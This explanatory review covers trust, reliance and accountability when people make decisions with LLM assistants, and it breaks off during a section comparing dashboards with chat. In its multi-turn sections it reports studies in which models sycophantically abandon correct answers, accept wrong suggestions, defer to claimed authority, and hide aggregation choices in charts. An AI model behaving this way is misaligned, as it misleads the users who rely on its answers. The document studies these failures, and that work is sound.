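# Trust and accountability when people make decisions in dialogue with AI systems that return answers and graphs

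## What the systems do, and how trust, reliance and responsibility are defined

A decision support system is software that supplies information or advice for a decision that a person makes. In manufacturing, it is usually still a dashboard, a fixed screen of charts, tables and filters that the user reads and operates directly (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*). Newer systems called conversational assistants answer in natural language and take earlier messages into account. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces answers word by word. A user can type a question about company data, get back a sentence and a chart, and refine the question in further turns, where a turn is one message by the user or the system. Researchers study how far people trust the answers, how much they check them, and whom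 others hold responsible for the resulting decision.

Suppose a production manager sees that output on her line fell last week and asks such an assistant why. It replies that short stoppages on machine 7 caused most of the loss, and includes a bar chart of lost minutes for each machine. She asks whether both shifts show the same pattern, and a second chart suggests that they do. She then asks whether a new batch of material could be the cause, and the assistant replies that the stoppages began two days before the batch arrived. Although none of the three replies recommended stopping anything, she stops machine 7 for an inspection, and the line is idle for half a day.

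The software had to interpret the manager's question before it could draw the first chart. "Output" might mean units made or units that passed quality control. "Fell" requires an earlier week for comparison. Lost minutes can be a total or an average per shift, and planned maintenance may or may not belong in the same bar as a breakdown. The person who built a dashboard made these choices once for every reader, but in a conversation the software makes them again with each question, and the manager may never learn how.

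### From dashboards to assistants that write code

Attempts to draw charts from plain-language requests are much older than LLMs. Narechania, Srinivasan and Stasko (2020), in *NL4DV*, trace them to a 2001 prototype by Cox and colleagues, which accepted well-structured commands. Later research systems tried to handle looser wording. One, DataTone, detected ambiguous words and let users choose the intended meaning from drop-down menus.

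In an example from *Eviza* (2016), a user looks at a map of earthquakes in the United States and types "find large earthquakes near California". Neither "large" nor "near" has a fixed meaning in the data. The program sets "large" to magnitude 5 and above and "near" to within 100 miles of the state's border, highlights the matching points, and adds a control for each term so that the user can change these settings. In *Applying Pragmatics Principles for Interaction with Visual Analytics*, Setlur and colleagues (2017) built a successor, Evizeon, around pragmatics, the part of linguistics that deals with how context fixes meaning. It let users ask follow-up questions that depended on the previous question for their meaning. According to *Snowy* (2021), a paper on suggesting questions to users, the software company Tableau drew on both systems for a commercial feature, Ask Data, which could group,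 aggregate, filter and sort data in response to a typed question.

NL4DV was a toolkit for programmers building tools of this type. Given a table of data and a question, it identified the columns the question referred to, inferred the analytic task (such as a comparison, trend or correlation), and listed suitable charts. With a table of films, "Create a histogram showing distribution of IMDB ratings" specifies the column, task and chart. "Visualize rating and budget" specifies neither a task nor a chart, and "rating" could refer to any of three columns. NL4DV's output marked which parts it had inferred and which words were ambiguous, so that developers could show this uncertainty to users. Developers could also find and fix its mistakes. For example, it treated a column called "Day" with numbers from 1 to 31 as a quantity, which could produce a histogram where a line chart over time was wanted,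 but the developer could inspect and override that interpretation.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accept far less constrained requests. The model writes analysis code, the software runs it, and the user receives a chart with a written interpretation. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 ChatGPT sessions by 20 people with no training in charts or data analysis and catalogued what happened under 64 headings. The faults included undisclosed choices of aggregation, switches between sum, average and median from one session to the next, and references to a chart that did not exist. Because the sessions used two small datasets, on films and cars, the catalogue is better evidence that such faults occur than of how common they would be in a factory. An undisclosed choice of aggregation could still mislead the production manager, because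 a machine that runs on every shift can have the most lost minutes in total but an ordinary number per hour of running.

The old tools displayed their interpretation of a vague word next to the chart. An LLM assistant can do the same, but its design doesn't require it to. Lee and colleagues add another difficulty: the user is supposed to evaluate the chart and also use it as evidence to evaluate the accompanying sentence. If the code dropped the night shift by mistake, the sentence and the chart would still agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

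### Trust and reliance

Believing an answer is separate from acting on it, and most of the research depends on this distinction. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of studies of autopilots, process control and similar machinery, gives the standard account. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. Beliefs about the system shape the person's attitude, which shapes her intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. A manager may trust the assistant but still leave machine 7 running because an order has to go out that evening. She may also distrust it but stop the machine because she has no time to check and a breakdown would cost more than an inspection.

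Another widely cited definition, from organisational research, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, still uses a version of it. In Lee and See's sequence, that willingness is an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude. Two questionnaires on "trust" can therefore measure slightly different things, though under both definitions reliance is what people do.

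Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. They also include paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Automation bias is a related term for the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking.

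Lee and See argue that trust should match what the system can do, a match they call calibration. They also want trust to have resolution and specificity. Resolution is the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. A manager whose trust is specific might accept the assistant's count of stoppages, which is arithmetic on a log, but doubt its explanation of what caused them. An assistant that presents both in the same fluent paragraph gives her little help in telling them apart.

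The available evidence suggests that people's attitude towards a system partly predicts how they use it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reports an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a trusting disposition simply led to careless use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice, and found a correlation of 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the system's explanations (what it shows about why it gave an output) reported relying on it more, while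 people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less.

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show that the reliance was appropriate, because users might be following bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not show whether a user relies on a system appropriately.

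### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility here means being the one to whom a decision and its outcome are properly attributed. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a plant director who wants to know why the line stood idle for half a day and an order went out late. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. The company might be liable if the late order harms a customer.

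These can fall on different people or organizations in the same event. The company may have to pay for a decision that everyone attributes to the manager. She may owe the director an explanation that she cannot fully give, because her reasons include a chart whose code she never saw. The conversation log helps because it preserves every question and reply, but it does not record how long she looked at the second chart.

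Experiments on reliance mostly assume who is responsible. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) borrows its set-up from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and is by definition responsible for the final decision. Raees and Papangelis find the same premise in every approach they reviewed: the person stays in control and carries responsibility. This is a reasonable rule for the laboratory, and legal duties of human oversight rest on a similar idea, but it does not establish whom other people blame or how much control a person has after three persuasive replies. Lee and See even describe trust as involving a person making herself vulnerable by delegating responsibility for actions to another party.

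### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring reliance by counting how often people accept the system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. They argue that such a count mixes cases where the advice changed the user's answer with cases where she would have given the same answer anyway, so that her acceptance may have nothing to do with the advice. They also see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI led into an error and a person who would have made that error alone.

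Their remedy is to take the user's own answer first. She decides, sees the advice, and then decides again. All cases in which the first answer and the advice agree drop out, since nobody can tell from them whom she relied on. The remaining cases yield two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a user who was wrong at first, and received correct advice, switched to it.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a user who was right at first, and received wrong advice, kept to her own answer.

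Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 100% and have to be considered together. A user who always accepts the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

In a simple example, the manager makes 100 decisions about whether to stop a machine or let it run. Each time, she notes her own choice, sees the assistant's, and then makes the final one. We assume that she never changes her mind when the two agree.

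| Before the final decision | Decisions | What the manager does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Manager wrong, AI right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Manager right, AI wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **78** |

Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The manager alone would have been right in 60 cases and the assistant alone in 80. If she had always picked the better of the two answers, she would have been right in 90. With the assistant's help she is right 78% of the time, which is much better than deciding alone but slightly worse than always following the assistant.

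The manager beats the AI alone only if she rejects more wrong suggestions than right ones. Here she rejects 4 wrong suggestions and 6 right ones. Had she rejected the suggestion in 7 of the 10 cases where the AI was wrong, her total would have been 81. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so the manager's reliance does not meet their definition.

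The standard may be too strict in some settings. Schemmer and colleagues themselves point out that some errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise, while others are random. If the assistant's 20 errors were all random, paying closer attention would not help her spot them, and the sensible policy would be to follow whichever party is right more often. The highest accuracy she could reach would then be 80%, not the 90% in the example.

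Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the same 100 decisions. Figliè and colleagues list three ways in which researchers identify excessive reliance. The first is that the user accepts advice more often than the system is right. The manager relies too much by this test, because her final choice matches the AI's in 90 cases and the AI is right in 80. The second is that the user accepts wrong advice more often than right advice. The manager does not rely too much by this test, because she accepts 16 of 20 wrong suggestions (80%) and 74 of 80 right ones (about 93%). The third is that the user gives up correct answers for wrong advice more often than she gives up wrong answers for correct advice. The manager does not rely too much by this test either, because she does the former in 6 of 10 cases (60%) and the latter in 24 of 30 (80%). The rate of over-reliance also depends on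 the definition. The older approach counts every wrong suggestion that ends up as the final decision, which gives 16 out of 20. Schemmer's approach leaves out the ten of those cases in which her own answer was already wrong, which gives 6 out of 10. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the older approach and ten used Schemmer's, so a percentage for "over-reliance" is hard to interpret without knowing which approach was used.

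Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most. Participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice in 29.6% of cases without this explanation and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The share who resisted wrong advice was similar in both groups (71.9% without the explanation and 69.5% with it). The explanations thus reduced under-reliance without a measurable rise in over-reliance, which an accuracy score alone could not have shown. Accuracy after advice was 54% without the explanation and 56% with it, not significantly above participants' accuracy alone, so neither group met the definition of appropriate reliance. The AI was right about 86% of the time on such reviews, but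 the researchers chose the examples so that half its verdicts were wrong. With the usual mix, correct advice would have been far more common, and the participants' reluctance to switch would have led to many more errors.

### Measuring reliance in a conversation

Both measures need a first answer that the user reached independently, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one. The production manager has no such answer, because she asked why output fell without knowing herself. When she forms a view on the second or third turn, the assistant's first reply has already shaped it. It is also unclear which reply counts as the advice. The first might be wrong and the third might correct it, or the assistant might be right about the machine but wrong about the cause.

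A researcher could have the user write down a guess before she opens the chat, but this would change the behaviour the researcher is trying to measure. Asking people for their own answer first is a known method of making them think harder about advice, and is one form of what researchers call cognitive forcing.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in an LLM's replies and defined over-reliance as the extent to which those errors appeared in the final submission. Their 77 participants ranked items for a survival scenario, summarised an article and planned a trip, while a browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Participants who let more errors through tended to skip the careful reading of the task at the start and to copy whole blocks of text.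 Some of them hesitated over a wrong reply, asked a follow-up question about it, and accepted it anyway. That last pattern is directly relevant to the manager, whose two follow-up questions look like checking. These correlations do not establish that any of the habits caused the errors to remain.

An experimenter who plants errors does not need the user's first answer, but loses information without it. In the worked example, 16 of the AI's 20 wrong suggestions survive into the final decision. From the final decisions alone, the experimenter cannot separate the 6 in which the advice misled the manager from the 10 in which she would have gone wrong unaided. In the survival task, Liu and colleagues included a trial without the LLM, which gives some basis for comparison. A count of surviving errors also does not measure under-reliance, since a user who distrusted every reply would get a perfect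 score. The count depends heavily on the set-up as well. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the LLM and set the time limits so that they would need it. Their percentages therefore do not show how often people miss errors at work, where nobody has chosen the errors and there may be time to check the machine in person.

The remaining way to measure reliance is to ask people what they would do. Figliè and colleagues compared a dashboard with an LLM assistant among 134 industrial decision-makers, on tasks similar to the production manager's. The dashboard gave its users no AI recommendations to accept or reject, so an acceptance rate could not be used to compare the groups. They therefore measured intended reliance, which is how willing participants said they were, after trying the system, to use it for later decisions. This allows a fair comparison between two very different interfaces,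 but Figliè and colleagues state explicitly that intended reliance precedes behaviour and does not measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of around 0.4 between stated and actual reliance, so a manager saying she is cautious about an assistant is weak evidence that she would have left machine 7 running.

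## What repeated exchange should achieve in theory, and how models behave when questioned

The production manager has heard machine 7 running and knows who was on shift, while the assistant has the complete log of stoppages. Because they have different information, a conversation could lead to a better judgement than either would reach alone. Mathematical results show when this will happen for idealised reasoners, but some of the conditions are concrete enough to check against real models.

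### The agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann published a theorem about Bayesians, people who assign a probability to each possibility and revise it by the rules of probability whenever they learn something. Suppose two Bayesians start with the same probability for some event (their common prior), then see different evidence and each arrive at a new probability (a posterior). If the posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong requirement, because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

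The two never have to show each other their evidence. If the manager learns that an equally careful reasoner with the same starting point reached a much lower estimate, she can infer that it had information she lacked, which is a reason to lower her own. Later work turned this idea into a procedure. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1982 proof by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that two Bayesians who take turns announcing their posteriors agree after finitely many rounds if the number of possible states of the world is finite. In 2005 Aaronson showed that they come close to agreement after a number of messages that does not depend on how complicated the subject is.

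The assumptions are hard to meet. Both parties need the same correct prior, and both must calculate perfectly, which may be infeasible even for a computer. A manager and an LLM have no shared prior about machine 7 that either could write down.

### Pooling two pieces of evidence

Suppose they do anyway, and that machine 7 is initially as likely to have a fault as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The manager hears a noise that is three times as likely to come from a faulty machine as from a fault-free one. Her odds of a fault rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The assistant finds a vibration reading that is half as likely from a faulty machine as from a fault-free one, so the assistant's odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the noise and the reading are independent among faulty machines, and also among fault-free ones, the factors multiply. The pooled odds are 1 × 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, which is 60%.

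Two ideal reasoners would reach the same estimate by exchanging probabilities. The assistant reports 33%. The manager knows that it started from even odds, so she infers that its evidence halved them. She halves her own odds and announces 60%. The assistant infers from that figure that her evidence tripled the odds, and raises its estimate to 60%.

There are easier ways to agree:

| How the two reach agreement | Final probability of a fault |
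|---|---|
| The manager insists and the assistant gives in | 75% |
| The manager defers to the assistant | 33% |
| They take the average of their numbers | 54% |
| Each takes the other's evidence into account | 60% |

Someone who sees only that the two agree cannot tell which of these happened, so agreement alone does not show whether the answer is good. Yet how they reached agreement can change the decision. If an inspection costs half as much as running a faulty machine, the manager should stop the machine whenever the probability of a fault is above 50%. At 60% she should stop it, but if she had deferred to the assistant, she would let it run. If the inspection costs 70% as much, the threshold rises to 70% and she should let the machine run, but if the assistant had deferred to her, she would still believe the probability was 75% and would stop it.

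Multiplying also assumes that the manager's evidence is independent of the assistant's, and a chat can easily make that untrue. If she mentioned the noise in her question, the assistant's 33% may already account for it, in which case multiplying would count it twice.

Even perfect reasoners can agree without pooling what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example that also applies to the factory. Suppose a machine jams whenever exactly one of two things has changed, the material or the feed setting, and each has an independent 50% chance of having changed. The manager knows only about the material, and the assistant knows only about the setting. Each puts the chance of a jam at 50%, so they agree at once and neither learns anything from the other's number. If the manager had typed that the material was new, the assistant could have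 told her for certain whether the machine would jam. The example supports exchanging reasons as well as conclusions, which conversation in ordinary language at least permits.

### Agreement without perfect reasoners

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces perfect rationality with a weaker requirement. The protocol runs over many days:

1. Each day brings a new case. The model has its data and the human has hers.
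2. The model announces a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a fault.
3. The human replies with her own number, which may take the model's into account.
4. They continue in turn until two successive numbers differ by no more than a chosen margin, ε.
5. Both then learn what actually happened, and the next day begins.

The requirement is a form of calibration, which ordinarily means that claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Collina and colleagues require this to hold for each possible latest message from the other party, and they call the condition conversation calibration. For example, across all the days on which the manager had just announced 75% and the assistant answered 60%, the machine must turn out to be faulty 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the manager's replies to the assistant. A Bayesian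 with a correct prior satisfies this automatically, but much simpler reasoners can too, because the condition doesn't depend on anything before the latest message.

If both parties satisfy this condition over enough days, they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions.

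If the manager announces 75% and the assistant replies with a calibrated 60%, replacing her number with the assistant's lowers the average squared error on such days by exactly the square of the gap, 0.15² or 0.0225. Each round that ends without agreement, meaning with a gap of at least ε, therefore lowers the error by at least ε². The average error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so if a fraction δ of the days lasted K rounds, δ × K × ε² could not exceed 1.

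The bound is loose. It allows 1,000 rounds to reach agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, while the manager in the example asked three questions. A second version suits her better because the parties exchange only recommended actions, such as "stop" or "run". They finish when each considers the other's suggestion nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same settings, where ε now measures a difference in the value of the outcome.

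Collina and colleagues assume that the human is calibrated. For the model, they give an algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever the other party is. The algorithm learns from outcomes, so someone has to record each day whether machine 7 really was faulty. A company that asks its assistant a different question each week and never checks the answers cannot use it.

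A manager can also be calibrated while simply deferring to the assistant. If the machine is faulty on a third of the days on which the assistant reports 33%, a manager who repeats "33%" every time is calibrated too. The two agree in the second round without using the noise she heard. The later paper by Collina and colleagues rules this out with a stricter condition. On the days that share a given pair of messages, each party's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of the best rule, from a chosen family, that it could have applied to its own information. The manager who only repeats "33%" fails this condition because she could have predicted more accurately by giving a higher probability on the days with the noise.

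The paper's guarantee of pooling requires one more condition. Whenever the combined information allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party's own information must allow a prediction slightly better than a constant guess. The noise and the vibration reading meet this condition, but the jamming machine does not. When both conditions hold, the protocol reaches predictions about as accurate as those of the best rule, again from a chosen family, that uses both parties' information.

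### When information arrives in pieces

An ordinary LLM assistant does not run this protocol, but it might behave roughly as the theory requires, and researchers can test much of that without human users. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) comes closest to testing the calibration condition. It measured whether a model's confidence stayed calibrated at every turn while the other side tried to persuade it to change its answers, and found that this feedback could mislead models and make their confidence less accurate. As a remedy, it proposes using a second model to estimate the first one's confidence from the conversation so far.

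The timing of evidence should also make no difference. For a Bayesian, tripling the odds and then halving them gives the same result as doing both at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs behave the same way. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, each complete in a single message, and split them into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later turn revealed at most one further detail. Another LLM played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers tested 15 models, the newest from spring 2025, and ran every instruction ten times in each format.

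Performance fell by 39% on average relative to the single-message version. Models that received all the pieces together in one list kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. One of the six tasks was to write a database query from a plain-language question, which is close to what the manager's assistant has to do. On that task, GPT-4.1 fell from 93% correct to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97% to 44%.

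Laban and colleagues compared good and bad runs of the same instruction and found that most of the loss came from inconsistency. The score in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two managers who gave the same details in the same order could therefore receive answers of very different quality. The models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the details, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own earlier attempts. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction over two turns was enough to cause the problem.

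Repeating the information helped only partly. When every user message restated all the earlier ones, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it was given the complete instruction. Restating everything once at the end raised the score to 77%, but a real user does not know which turn will be the last.

Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is less uniform. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison and found that the loss depended on the combination of task and model. It was fairly steady across models for describing tables in words but varied widely between models for code and mathematics. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used questions that require several facts and found that giving the model a search system improved its answers but did not remove the loss. The best search method had the largest absolute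 drop.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested a harder situation, in which the user changes or replaces the request during the conversation. The largest relative drops in performance were around 30%, including DeepSeek V3.2's on database questions. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 also did worse as the changes became more complex. The production manager changes her request in this way when she moves from one machine to a comparison of shifts and then to the material.

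More encouragingly, new evidence can lead a model to correct its answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 medical cases, a few findings at a time. The models committed too early, with over 55% of answers coming in the first two turns. But when they revised an answer, they went from wrong to right up to 10.6 times as often as from right to wrong. The tests that follow give the model a suggestion or an objection but no new evidence.

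### Suggestions without evidence

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions from two sets of exam questions and one set of published cases. In the baseline, a model saw the question with all its possible answers. In the conversational version, it first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn introduced another wrong answer and invited the model to keep its choice or switch. A single wrong switch ended the run. Small risks add up over the turns, so a model with a 5% chance of switching wrongly at each turn would keep only 86% of its right answers after three turns.

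A second experiment tested whether models switched answers selectively. The first turn offered a wrong answer and "none of the above". If the model correctly chose "none of the above", the second turn offered either the right answer or another wrong one. The ranges below cover the three sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy lost over the turns (points) | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions adopted |
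|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (tested January 2026) | 0.8–2.5 | 89–93% | 4–21% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 5.5–16.8 | 91–94% | 15–53% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | 1.0–5.2 | 72–88% | 22–47% |
| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 47.8–64.2 | 47–53% | 47–49% |
| Mean of all 17 | 13.5–17.3 | 66–71% | 36–48% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise "blind switching", in which a model adopts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. The three larger Qwen 3 models and a few of the smallest models behave this way, but GPT-5.2 does not, and the term overstates how indiscriminately the models switch on average.

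The Qwen 3 results are also odd because all three models ended with about 6% of answers correct on one set of questions and about 13% on the other two, almost regardless of model size. A coin toss at every turn would give 6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three. The figures were nearly the same when "none of the above" was the answer to keep. This suggests the models were hardly responding to the medical content in this format, which makes their results poor evidence about persuasion. Without these three models, the mean loss of accuracy is roughly 7 to 10 points.

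The adoption rates also show roughly how much an assistant's agreement should raise a user's confidence. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a worn bearing at 50%, suggests it, and the assistant accepts. She should multiply her odds by the rate at which the assistant accepts right suggestions, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On GPT-5.2's worst set of questions that ratio is about 4, which would raise her estimate from 50% to 81%. For GPT-4o at its worst it is 1.8, which would raise it to 64%. For Qwen 3 32B it is about 1, so her estimate should stay at about 50%. These rates come from clinical questions and would differ in a factory, but the calculation shows why an assistant that accepts most suggestions is a poor check on them.

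Models were also worse at keeping a correct "none of the above" than a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.2 kept the correct diagnosis through every turn on 76% to 90% of questions, but kept "none of the above" on only 49% to 70%. GPT-4o kept "none of the above" on 19% to 41%. Similarly, if the stoppage log does not show what caused the stoppages, an assistant may correctly say so at first but then accept the manager's third guess at the cause.

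A model's final answer can also depend on whom the user credits with a suggestion. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the 1,035 cases from *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* with seven models, including GPT-5-mini and four medical ones. After giving its diagnosis, each model was shown the same wrong alternative, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours without medical training. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. Because the two prompts differed in more than the source, *ROUNDS* also included a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% with the clinicians and 71.8% with the neighbours.

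Some of this shift may be sensible use of advice rather than sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A clinician's opinion is evidence, and a Bayesian should give it more weight than a neighbour's. Every suggestion in this comparison was wrong, so following them had to lower accuracy. In a further test the model read the opinions of five clinicians, some right and some wrong, and accuracy rose with the number who supported the right diagnosis, even when the majority stayed the same. The size of the shift is harder to defend. Med42-70B, a medical model, got 72% of one set of dermatology cases right after the neighbours' suggestion and 14% after the clinicians', although it had all the clinical findings in both conditions. A manager who tells a model that the head of maintenance suspects the bearing may get back little more than that opinion.

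### "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer often has no alternative to offer and just asks whether the assistant is sure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average across seven tasks when asked this question. That figure does not show whether the changes did harm. The overall sycophancy rate in SycEval, a widely used test, has the same weakness, since *FIGS* (2026) reports that it includes changes from wrong to right.

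Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted separately how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones after being challenged. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a reply, and answered again. When allowed a long reply, Qwen3-4B got 660 of 1,000 questions right at first. After the challenge, it abandoned about 90 right answers but corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens (a few sentences), the model corrected far fewer errors and its accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

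Asking a model "are you sure?" changes its accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The question raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B met this condition, with 66% of its first answers right and a threshold of about 76%. The condition is harder for a more accurate assistant to meet because it has more right answers to lose. An assistant that is right 90% of the time must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones for the question to raise its accuracy.

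*Not One Belief* (2026), however, used short factual questions and found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. A specific alternative answer in the user's message had far more influence than the expression of doubt. The two results may be compatible, because a model can sometimes find an error by working through a problem again, but this is less likely to help when it has misremembered a fact. Lee's models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so neither the gain nor the threshold should be assumed to apply to the large assistants that companies use.

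Making a model more stubborn is not clearly a solution, because it may also correct fewer of its mistakes. When Lee altered the internal state of Qwen3-4B so that it never abandoned a right answer, its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. That test allowed no reasoning before the second answer, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off with several methods of training and steering models. Methods that made models yield less to unsupported pressure often made them revise less when revision was justified. In the factory example, an assistant that never changed its answer would stay at 33% whatever the manager had heard.

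### What simulated users cannot show

None of these experiments had a person talking to the model. The experiments by Guo, by Fang and by Lee sent fixed messages, while Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. Laban and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything the task needs and never wanders off the subject. They also concede that revealing one detail per turn can seem unrealistic and adversarial. The 39% could therefore be higher or lower with real users.

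Simulated users differ from people in ways that matter here. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, varied less, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which LLM played the user. Assistants also did worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones with simulated users than with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The available checks on simulators are also weak. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user favour one assistant, which changed the rankings, and none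 of three sets of checks detected the bias.

A better simulator would still not show what a person decides. When a model abandons a right answer, that counts as an error in the test, but a manager who has heard the noise herself might notice the change and ignore it. She might also have believed the first answer and never questioned it. Tests without users provide no evidence on whether people accept or reject advice, which the measures of reliance require, or on whether people's own replies are calibrated, which the agreement protocol requires.

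## Experiments comparing conversation with fixed advice

Earlier experiments with human participants used fixed advice rather than conversation. A person saw a case, one recommendation from an AI and perhaps an explanation, and then decided. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI to reach complementary performance, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. Previous studies had reported gains from explanations, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team, so participants would have done best to copy it. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. The advice raised joint accuracy above that of either partner alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more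 likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations helped people accept correct advice without measurably increasing over-reliance. In a conversation, users can ask for the explanations they want, and they will probably see more of them per decision. If each explanation makes users more willing to accept the advice regardless of its quality, they may end up worse off.

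### Explanations by dashboard and by chat

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared conversation with fixed advice in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* Their 306 online participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose the ten cases so that the AI was right on seven. In a pilot study, people without AI were right about 60% of the time.

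There were five groups:

- **Verdict only.** Participants saw the AI's verdict without any explanation.
- **Dashboard.** Participants could also open tabs with five kinds of explanation. These covered the facts that weighed most in the verdict, the general effect of any one fact, the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, the verdict for an altered application, and the path through a decision tree.
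- **Scripted chat.** Participants got the same explanations by picking questions from buttons and menus in a chat window.
- **Steered chat.** This worked like the scripted chat, but it also brought up the three facts the participant had named as most important to her first decision.
- **LLM chat.** Participants typed whatever they liked, and GPT-4 chose an explanation and put the result into words.

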